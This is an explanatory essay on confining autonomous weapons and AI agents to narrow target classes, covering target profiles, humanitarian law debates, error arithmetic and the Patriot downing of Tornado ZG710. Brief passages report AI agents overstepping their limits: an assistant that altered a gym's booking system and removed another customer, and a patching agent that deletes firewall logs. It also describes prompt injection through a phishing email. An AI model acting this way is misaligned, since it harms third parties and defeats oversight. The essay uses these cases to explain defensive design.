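# Narrow target classes as a containment strategy for autonomous systems

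## What it means to confine an autonomous system to a narrow class

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once switched on, acts without a person approving each action. Designers often confine such a system to one sharply defined kind of object or task, called its target class. For example, a missile may home only on radar transmitters, and an office program may read only one person's calendar. A machine that can act on only one kind of thing should be safer than one that can act on anything, though this is open to question. Armed forces have relied on such restrictions for decades, and companies now write them for AI software.

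Anti-radiation weapons are missiles or drones that home on radio emissions, usually those of a radar. One is the American HARM missile, which targets fixed and mobile enemy air defence systems that carry radar, according to Air Combat Command's fact sheet *AGM-88 HARM* (2022). Another is the Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) that can wait in the air over an area until it finds something to attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) gives the drone's targets as enemy radars and calls it fully autonomous.

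A close-in weapon system is a short-range gun or missile mount that can detect, track and shoot at incoming threats automatically. American warships have carried one, the Phalanx gun, since 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, a fact file from 2021, lists its targets as anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. The current model can also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones, so its target class has grown.

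An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file access, email or payments. Its class is the list of tools it may call and the data each tool may access. A narrow calendar agent can access only the requesting user's meetings, and a narrow email agent can write to only one inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes two common mistakes, a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings and an assistant with write access to any inbox.

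### Attacking a place and attacking a kind of thing

In the discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, described how autonomous weapons differ from an ordinary gun. Diplomats at the United Nations had by then discussed autonomous weapons for five years without agreeing on a definition. Moyes proposed a model with three stages: sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the system applies force at a particular time and place if certain conditions hold. No person takes part between the sensing and the force. The process is limited to the area the system can reach and the period for which it stays active.

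A system can fit the model without a computer. In a landmine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is a spring that gives way under enough load, and the force is the explosion.

Drawing on remarks by the researcher Heather Roff, Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". Artillery shells and ordinary bombs are of the first kind. A commander judges that the target is at a certain spot and directs the weapon there. The target can be anything that has a location, and the weapon needs no description of it. The intelligence may be faulty or the shell may go astray, but a person has chosen the spot. With a landmine or a missile-defence gun, people supply a target description and an area, and sensor data determine where and when the weapon strikes. IAI advertises that crews can launch its Harpy without prior intelligence on the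 target's location.

Some weapons, such as certain guided missiles, fall in between. A person selects a specific radar signal, and the missile then homes in on its source. The person has chosen the individual target, or at least its trace on a sensor, but not the point of impact.

A bomb needs no target class because the person in charge chooses where and when it strikes. The class starts to matter when a system makes those choices, because it then has to identify targets by the class description instead of having a person look at them.

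Moyes wrote only about weapons, but the three stages fit an AI agent reasonably well. The agent receives emails, files and web pages, the model selects an action, and a tool call changes something in the world. A user who asks an agent to pay the month's invoices has named a "what", but the invoices in the folder determine which payments go out. The fit is looser at the middle stage because a mine's trigger is a single threshold, whereas nobody can write down a threshold that captures how a language model computes its response to a page of text.

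### The profile and the intended set

Sensors detect signals such as radio waves at some frequency or an echo moving at some speed, not an enemy radar or a hostile missile as such. Designers therefore pick a pattern of sensor data, called the target profile, to stand in for the target class. The intended set is what the designers and users want the system to act on. Moyes lists weight as the profile for many landmines, the shape of a heat source for some anti-armour munitions, sound for certain torpedoes and radar signature for certain anti-missile systems. The host of Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* calls profiles a simplification of reality. The term "target profile" has since spread. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) bases its definition of an autonomous weapon on it: after a person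 activates the weapon, sensor information that matches a generalised target profile triggers the strike.

Moyes uses two kinds of mine to show the gap between a profile and the intended set. A common anti-personnel mine goes off when more than 10 kg presses on its plate. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but the plate responds only to load, so a farmer, most children, a large dog or a loaded cart can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg. Far fewer things press that hard on the ground, so its profile is narrower and excludes a person who merely stands on the plate.

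The higher threshold excludes most people and animals, so the unintended victims are largely civilian traffic, since a bus or a tractor exceeds 150 kg as easily as an army truck does. The designers meant to target vehicles, but the mine responds to anything that presses on it with more than 150 kg, which can include a person on foot. Moyes cites work by sports scientists at Loughborough University for a 2001 report by the campaign group Landmine Action. The scientists found that a person jumping down from the back of a goods vehicle can press hard enough to set off an anti-vehicle mine, and that a skipping child can quite easily exceed 150 kg. This happens because the plate measures force, and a body presses harder when landing than at rest. A 40 kg child passes the threshold by landing with a little under four times body weight.

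The gap between what fits a weapon's profile and what it is intended to target varies in size. If a weapon responded only to the recorded sounds of individual enemy ships, very little else would fit its profile. But Moyes holds that a profile only ever approximates intent, and that the mismatch is more likely to cause harm the longer a system runs and the more things it encounters.

AI agents show a similar gap between what a system will do and what its user wants. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. It was carrying out the user's task, but in a way the user had never approved.

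### Names for the errors

A false positive occurs when something outside the intended set fits the profile and the system acts on it, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. A false negative occurs when something in the intended set doesn't fit the profile and the system lets it pass, as when a fraudulent email gets through a spam filter.

The base rate is how common real targets are among all the things the system meets. Kitchens produce burnt toast far more often than house fires, so most of the alarms a household hears are false even with a good smoke alarm. Moyes cites a 2003 Russian working paper, which put the probability that modern anti-vehicle fuzes can classify their object at over 0.95. A reviewer likewise cannot work out from that figure alone how many of the mine's victims will be military vehicles, because that also depends on which vehicles use the road.

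These errors can happen without anyone trying to cause them, whereas in spoofing someone deliberately produces a signal or input that the system mistakes for a member of its class. A fraudster spoofs caller display, for example, by making a bank's number appear on a victim's telephone. The equivalent for AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent mistakes that text for an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

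### Recognition and enforced limits

Designers can narrow a system by restricting what it recognises, such as by raising the weight that triggers a mine from 10 kg to 150 kg. They can also enforce a limit that holds even when the system misidentifies something. A drone with an hour's fuel can fly for no more than an hour, and a payment agent capped at 200 dollars cannot lose more than that, even if a forged invoice deceives it. Proposals for regulating weapons tend to include both kinds of restriction. The ICRC wants states to restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and also the duration, area and scale of its operation.

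The best-known rule about limits in computer security is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. It grew out of early shared computers. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles in 1974 from work on Multics, a system that let many people use one machine, and expanded the article into a tutorial with Michael Schroeder the next year. That tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave eight principles, including least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs need checking when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know".

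A companion principle, credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to deny everything by default and list only what the system permits. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which a user soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. A target class is a list of permissions, though a weapon can apply the list only through its profile.

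Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a concrete example of an enforced limit, in hardware that lets several programs share one computer's memory. While a program runs, a register holds the lowest memory address the program may use and the number of locations beyond that address. Extra circuitry checks every memory reference against the register. The check is the same whether the program is correct, faulty or malicious, because it depends only on the address. The scheme works because only a supervisor program can alter the register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for the same property in AI agents, which should be unable to override their constraints or modify their own privileges.

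One of the Directorate's scenarios shows how an agent's permissions can extend beyond its assigned task. A company sets up an agent to install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. The company intends the access for patching, but it also covers the firewall logs. When an insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up those logs, the agent deletes them.

Tighter permissions would have saved the logs, but they would not determine what the agent does within those permissions. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at the computer company Tymshare that could write debugging output to a file the user named. Such a program writes with its own permissions, which may cover files the user has no right to change. Security engineers now call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone with few rights gets it to do what they could not do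 directly. The payment agent with a 200-dollar cap is vulnerable to this because it still has to tell genuine invoices from forged ones, even if every payment is within the cap.

### Two answers

Supporters argue that narrowing the target class removes most of the ways a system can err. A bus gives off no radar signal, so a weapon that homes on radar will not home on it. Nobody can trick an agent into sending money if the agent has no means of paying. A short list of triggers is also easier to test, and easier for a commander to understand before use. Current military practice partly supports this view. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and Moyes observes that certain anti-missile systems have caused less concern than landmines, despite some incidents. But most of these weapons also operate where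 civilians are absent, and nearly all have a human supervisor, so we cannot attribute their record to the narrow class alone.

Sceptics reply that narrowing leaves the same error, because something outside the intended class can still fit the profile the system responds to, and that an opponent will exploit this. A tight, well-known profile may even help the opponent by showing which signal to imitate or avoid. The ICRC counts spoofing and other deceptive countermeasures among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Sceptics can also cite Moyes, who warns that if weapons held their fire on detecting, say, an ambulance, people might find attacks acceptable in more situations and carry out more of them. A narrow class could have the same effect if commanders treat it as a substitute for keeping civilians away.

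Defenders and sceptics of narrowing disagree partly because they are counting different things. Defenders count the things that might fit the target profile by chance, and a tighter profile does reduce their number. Sceptics are concerned with how often an adversary will arrange a fit, and a base rate measured before the system went into use is little guide to that. Enforced limits help with both problems. For example, a drone that stays up for one hour instead of six meets fewer stray transmitters and gives an opponent less time to deceive it.

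## Deciding what may go in the class

A reviewer must first decide what a weapon's target class may contain. An army could precisely describe a radar, a truck or a soldier, and engineers could probably build a sensor that responds to each, but the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) treats the three very differently. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

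The ICRC would limit the class to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. It bases this limit on how autonomous weapons work, and a reviewer can check each step of its reasoning.

### Judging every strike in advance

Legal duties in war fall on people, so a commander must decide whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. Since an autonomous weapon finds its own target once it is active, the ICRC holds that the legal judgement must come before activation. It therefore treats each attack as beginning when a person switches the weapon on, even if the weapon fires hours later.

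At that moment the commander has no particular target to assess, so they must assess everything that might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area, at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for any relevant change that a person could reasonably foresee.

The ICRC accepts that nobody can meet this demand without strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes. One such constraint is to pick targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, so that a judgement made at activation will probably still be correct when the weapon strikes.

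### Nature, location, purpose and use

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian, and nobody may direct an attack at it. The four grounds in the first test cover different situations, for which the ICRC gives examples:

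- Nature: the object is military in itself, like a weapon, a military radar, a tank, a fighter jet or a warship.
- Location: the place matters to the fighting, as a hill may.
- Purpose: the enemy intends to put the object to military use, as with a bridge that its forces are about to cross.
- Use: the enemy is using the object now, as with a hotel that temporarily houses troops.

Tanks raise few of the problems that come with civilian objects the enemy uses, or intends to use, for military ends. A hotel that houses troops stops being a lawful target when they leave, and a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a target only while it does so. Purpose is even harder to put in a target profile, because a profile is a list made in advance, and nobody can list in advance the clues an attacker needs to work out the enemy's intentions. The treaty also tells attackers to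 presume, in case of doubt, that an object which normally serves civilians is civilian.

Objects that are military by nature are usually also easier to recognise. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine with one that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the submarine weapon, but similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger the truck weapon. A reviewer should still check legal stability and ease of recognition separately, because an object such as a hill is easy to recognise but changes status with the front line.

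Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that most of the experts they consulted thought autonomous weapons would identify such objects more reliably because the objects' military status never changes. That is too strong. A tank in a museum, or one that the attacker's own side captured yesterday, is still a tank, but destroying it would bring no military advantage. The ICRC is more careful and says only that the contribution of these objects varies less.

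### People

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its reason is again the stability of legal status, because a person's status can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop. Soldiers gain protection when they become *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning that they have surrendered or that wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left them defenceless.

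Sensors also cannot detect some of the evidence for a person's status. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, at least during the theft, yet the two would look the same on camera. The white flag is ambiguous too. Belgium and France are among the states that read it as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. The ICRC adds that if an army used large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender, they might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

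According to Bruun and colleagues, a number of states and experts see this as an objection to present technology and think machines may eventually match or surpass human recognition. That seems plausible for recognizing raised hands. But a better camera would not reveal the thief's motive, and a soldier on the spot might not know it either.

### A signature and a legal status

A weapon responds to an object's signature rather than to the legal description "military by nature". According to the ICRC, the weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects the profile, how reliably the software triggers the strike, and how accurately the strike lands. Engineers can test the sensors, software and aim on a range, but range tests can't settle whether the profile fits the definition, because that is a judgement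 about every object that shares the signature.

Radars are a good test case because they are among the clearest members of the permitted class. The ICRC lists *military* radars, but airports and merchant ships use radar too. A weapon can exclude most civilian radars by responding only to signals in a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. But the status of the same equipment can still vary with who uses it and for what. One radar may serve both air defence and airline traffic, in which case its loss also endangers passengers. An army can capture a radar and use it, and the signal won't show that the owner has changed. A manufacturer may also have sold the same model to a neutral neighbouring country. These are possibilities, not recorded incidents, and how often they arise will depend on the war. Before approving a model for the library, a reviewer can at least ask who else in the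 region operates it.

The class description also leaves out everything around the target. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar beside a hospital is just as military by nature as one in a desert, and it gives off the same signal. The ICRC points out that civilian harm depends on who is near the object, and therefore on where and when the strike happens, which the user may not know.

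The military advantage of destroying a radar can change too. It may be large on the first night of an air campaign and small after the campaign has moved elsewhere. According to the ICRC, an army that sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. That makes the advantage easier to estimate, but a hospital near the radar would still be at risk. The ICRC would therefore allow these weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, however well an army has chosen the target class.

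### Whether a class can be a "specific military objective"

A more basic legal worry is that naming a class may not be enough. Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack not directed at "a specific military objective". A commander who sends a weapon after any enemy radar in a valley has specified a kind of object and an area, but no individual radar.

Bruun and colleagues, in their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), drew on a November 2022 workshop where 27 legal experts discussed the meaning of "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. Some participants thought it could also cover a class of objectives, so that a weapon programmed to attack tanks may attack any tank. Others cited a rule against bombardment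 that treats several clearly separate objectives in a city, town or village as if they were one. They thought the law might prohibit sending one weapon against multiple distinct targets in the same mission.

The bombardment rule seems a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. It applies where civilians are concentrated and prohibits an army from shelling a whole town because there are three targets in it. A weapon that finds and strikes each radar separately does not do this. The words "a specific military objective" are harder to dismiss, and the standard commentaries on the treaty don't explain how specific an objective has to be.

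The experts also disagreed about what a user must foresee. Some thought it enough to know the type of target and the area, while others thought the law might also require knowing the time and exact place. The United States takes the permissive view. It holds that a commander may use a weapon against specific targets the commander did not know of when activating it, provided the weapon keeps to its programmed profile and a set area.

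If the strict reading is right, a narrow class can't make an autonomous weapon lawful, because every class has the same defect. Few governments seem to accept that reading. Governments have used missile-defence guns and radar-hunting drones for decades, and the ICRC itself proposes restricting such weapons, not banning them. Neither fact settles what the treaty means, but a reviewer can reasonably assume that a class can be specific enough. It is still unclear how general a class may be. Several of the SIPRI experts gave a weapon that "targets everything that moves" as an example of an unlawful one.

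### A pool narrowed in stages

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes target selection as a process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and uses NATO doctrine to show how. Sari thinks much of the confusion comes from treating it as a single choice.

NATO's governing council first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff find candidates and build a file on each, and reviewers check how accurate and current the information is. Each candidate then goes through validation, a formal review of whether it is a lawful target, and some are placed on a restricted or no-strike list. The commander ranks and approves those that remain. Immediately before an attack, the crew must confirm that the object they are aiming at is the approved target.

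People choose the target class, write its profile and set how close a match must be. The autonomous weapon takes over only the end of the targeting process.

This leads Sari to disagree with the ICRC about timing. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. The duty concerns the individual object, and knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature does not establish whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, in which the appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to accept that the character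 of a zone made attacks on it lawful. They looked at the status of the people targeted in each incident.

At activation there is no individual object to verify, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify at that point. The ICRC also holds that people may not delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari argues that these two positions together would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC does not believe that every such weapon is. Sari would drop the ban on delegation and let a machine carry out some or all of the check if it can meet the legal standard set for people and if the military disadvantage of involving a human would outweigh the added protection.

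The ICRC could reply that it asks commanders to ensure that *whatever* triggers a strike will be a military objective, and that a guarantee about every object in the area also covers each individual object. But that guarantee depends on the commander knowing that nothing else there fits the profile. Without that knowledge, the ICRC would say not to activate the weapon, while Sari would ask how good the machine's own check is. They disagree mainly about crowded or uncertain places, and about classes that are hard to recognise.

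Sari compares two weapons by how much of the legal classification the machine must do. In Sari's view, the radar-hunting Harpy does little, because the hostile emission it detects is the feature that defines the class. The second weapon is hypothetical and modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition made by the Israeli company Rafael. An army sends it to look for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would have to recognise them by learned features, rank the candidates, and follow a chosen one until impact, so much more would depend on how well those features match the legal category. Given the case of the captured radar, Sari seems a little generous to the Harpy, because an emission identifies a type of transmitter and not its owner. Still, a reviewer can use the comparison to favour classes with fewer steps between what the sensor measures and what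 makes the object a lawful target.

Sari also thinks that a proportionality assessment has to wait until the weapon has found its target, because the surroundings matter only then. That leaves an army three choices. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though nearly everyone agrees that current machines lack the judgement. Or the army can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes the weapon less useful. A weapon that senses only radio emissions can't do even that, because it can't detect a nearby hospital.

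### The case for wider classes

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defends autonomous weapons against most of these objections. The principle of distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only the military ones. The article argues that critics mistakenly apply this rule to weapons, when it governs attacks. The rule excludes a weapon altogether only if nobody can direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. Since all weapons have limitations, the article argues, a commander should ask whether a particular weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission.

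According to the article, identifying targets in wars between regular armies is often just a matter of recognising objects. No one could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, and an incoming missile can only be hostile. The article concedes that some weapons built to attack equipment, including anti-radiation missiles, can strike civilian objects by mistake.

The author extends the argument to people. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and machines can learn to recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle. The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot is not required to notice a wounded soldier in a trench, though an infantryman in that trench would have to spare him. The author would make the same allowance for the limits of a machine's sensors. Where fighters wear no uniform, a weapon could hold its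 fire until someone uses a gun against the people it is there to protect. The author admits that this rule would miss a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone.

Much of the argument is based on a hypothetical attack on a city command centre where between five and ten civilians work. The author supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The author concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal because it would kill more civilians. One objection is that the drone singles out a cleaner holding a mop. The author replies that the commander is attacking the command centre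 in both cases, and that a bomb can't tell people apart at all.

The example shows that a weapon with a flawed profile can be the least harmful one available, and the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would prohibit it. But the example's numbers are assumed, and a person chose the building. If a drone were sent to search a whole district for armed people, only the profile would direct the attack at anyone, and it would be much harder to describe the cleaner's death as incidental to an attack on something else.

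The two sides disagree most directly about vehicles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers an anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction machines, some of which it may strike by mistake. It argues that using the weapon could still be lawful if destroying the tanks matters enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the gain. The ICRC considers a similar weapon for attacking troop carriers and calls its use indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, however important the target. A reviewer has to choose between these positions before any error rate is of much use, because they differ on whether expected false positives can be weighed against the military gain or rule out using the weapon.

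### Where states stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a group of governmental experts. Sari quotes at length from the draft text that the group's chair issued on 5 June 2026. The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require users of all others to comply with existing law while exercising a level of human judgement and control that suits the context. Some delegations find that standard too vague. Sari complains that the draft gives no guidance on which parts of target selection an army may leave to the machine, but does not discuss whether the draft limits the types of target.

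The draft's definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator, even if people have fixed the set of potential targets or their characteristics. So an army could not escape the rules by limiting a weapon to a narrow class, such as a short list of radar types. The draft exempts a weapon only when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". That wording could revive the dispute among the SIPRI experts, since an army might describe all the radars in a valley as a group.

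The convention's members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but did not succeed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

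So the restriction to objects that are military by nature remains a recommendation, though most armed forces already follow it. Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review the legality of any new weapon. The ICRC believes that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants, and that an army must repeat the review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects targets. But states disagree about what existing law requires, so two careful reviewers in different countries could approve different classes. The new talks may not change that soon, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which, as ABC News notes, lets any one of them block an agreement.

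## Setting how wide the criteria are, and counting the expected errors

Once a reviewer has settled what a target class may contain, engineers have to express it in numbers. For a radar, they set ranges for height, speed, heading and angle of descent, and any object within all of these ranges fits the target profile. Image-recognition software usually uses a single threshold. The software scores how closely the object in each picture resembles a tank, for example, and someone decides how high the score must be for the weapon to treat the object as a tank.

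Some friendly aircraft fly like missiles for part of their journey, and some missiles fly in ways nobody expected. Ranges wide enough to catch nearly all the missiles also catch a fair number of aircraft, and narrowing them to spare most of the aircraft means missing some of the missiles. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but with a given sensor engineers mostly have to trade one for the other.

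### Counting the fits

A reviewer can estimate what a threshold will cost with two formulas. The first gives the number of wrongful engagements to expect:

*expected wrongful engagements = non-targets met × chance that one fits the profile × chance that the system or its crew engages a fit*

In symbols, W = N × f × e. The second formula gives the share of fits that are real:

*share of fits that are real = true fits ÷ all fits*

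If there are M real targets and each has a chance d of fitting the profile, the share is Md ÷ (Md + Nf).

In this example, which uses invented figures, a missile-defence battery watches an area while 2,000 friendly aircraft and 5 enemy missiles pass through. Broad criteria match 99% of the missiles and 0.5% of the aircraft. Tight criteria match 90% of the missiles and 0.05% of the aircraft. The table gives the average results for this case and for one in which the enemy fires nothing.

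| Criteria | Missiles present | True fits | Missiles missed | False fits | Share of fits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 33% |
| Tight | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 82% |
| Broad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Tight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The broad criteria correctly classify 99% of missiles and 99.5% of aircraft. But there are 400 aircraft for every missile, so two in three objects that fit the criteria are friendly aircraft. With the tight criteria, about four in five objects that fit are missiles, but the battery misses ten times as many missiles.

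When no missiles are in the air, every fit is false, whatever the threshold. A weapon may well spend a whole war searching for a kind of missile that the enemy doesn't own or never fires. Tightening the threshold cuts the average number of false fits from ten to one, but an average of one still means a 63% chance of at least one.

Which setting is better depends on how many missiles the enemy fires and on how the harm from a missile that gets through compares with the loss of an aircraft. Suppose the crew fires at everything that fits the criteria and always hits. Switching from broad to tight criteria then saves nine aircraft and lets through an extra 0.45 of a missile on average. The broad criteria are better only if a missile that gets through does more than 20 times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, which might be true of a chemical warhead over a crowded camp. If the enemy fired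 500 missiles, the same switch would still save nine aircraft but would let through 45 more missiles. The broad criteria would then be better unless losing an aircraft were more than five times as bad as letting a missile through.

The Patriot, an American ground-based system of radars, control stations and missile launchers, was used in the 2003 Iraq war with largely automatic operation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought this suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for that war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio the board gave as 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft.

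Patriots hit at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by American units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. The error rate per sortie, about 1 in 20,000 (two losses in 41,000 sorties), would look very good in a test report, but only 82% of the engagements were against real targets, the same share as for the tight criteria in the invented example.

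The record looks worse when divided by class. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. In Hawley's count, the only object a crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so that class produced one false engagement and no true ones.

Part of the mismatch was decades old. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode needs an operator's authorisation to fire, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies had advised against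 using the automatic mode against aircraft, but the Army came to rely on it after using Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into the first of the two losses. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

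The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the battery was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The track met every criterion for the class, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

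Patriot classifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many such missiles available around the world, and the RAF board called the criteria "very broad". ZG710 met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source quoted by FlightGlobal said that many coalition aircraft could meet the criteria.

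The broad criteria had some logic, since a manufacturer can't know which war a battery will be sent to, and a profile drawn from the world's missiles will work against any of them. Criteria based on Iraq's arsenal would have depended on intelligence and might have missed a missile bought in secret. But the generic profile put every friendly aircraft at risk of being mistaken for a missile, in order to guard against missiles that Iraq was not known to have. A reviewer can reduce this risk by revisiting the threshold before each deployment, even if the class stays the same.

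The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. ZG710 fitted the profile for only part of its descent, so how long a track must fit the profile is another threshold. A longer wait would probably have spared the Tornado, but against a real anti-radiation missile it would have used up some of the one minute available.

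The arithmetic above assumes that false fits were scattered at random among 2,000 aircraft, but in Kuwait they probably weren't. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, so other aircraft on the same approach would have flown much the same path past the same battery. The board noted that the route might have been different if its planners had considered where the Patriots were and which way they could fire. Aircraft on that approach may have been far more likely than average to fit the flight criteria, and their safety would then have depended on the transponder.

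The British and American accounts emphasised different causes. US Central Command said that a transponder failure led the system to misidentify the Tornado, and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. He listed the failed transponder, the wide criteria, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect an aircraft without a working transponder. The British account is more useful to a reviewer because transponders will sometimes fail, and if one failure is enough to make a friendly aircraft a target, repairing that transponder does not make the profile any safer.

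Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, offered a rival explanation in MIT Technology Review. He suggested that Patriot batteries standing close together had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft. The RAF board's account seems better supported for the Tornado, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses. Postol's explanation fits the loss of the F/A-18 better.

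### Checks that fail together

Designers add a second check because two unlikely failures should rarely coincide. Suppose that 0.5% of friendly aircraft fit the flight criteria and 2% have a dead transponder. If the two are unrelated, only 0.01% of aircraft, or 1 in 10,000, will have both problems. The multiplication is valid only when the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely. The general rule for two failures A and B is

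P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and if B always follows from A, the second check adds nothing.

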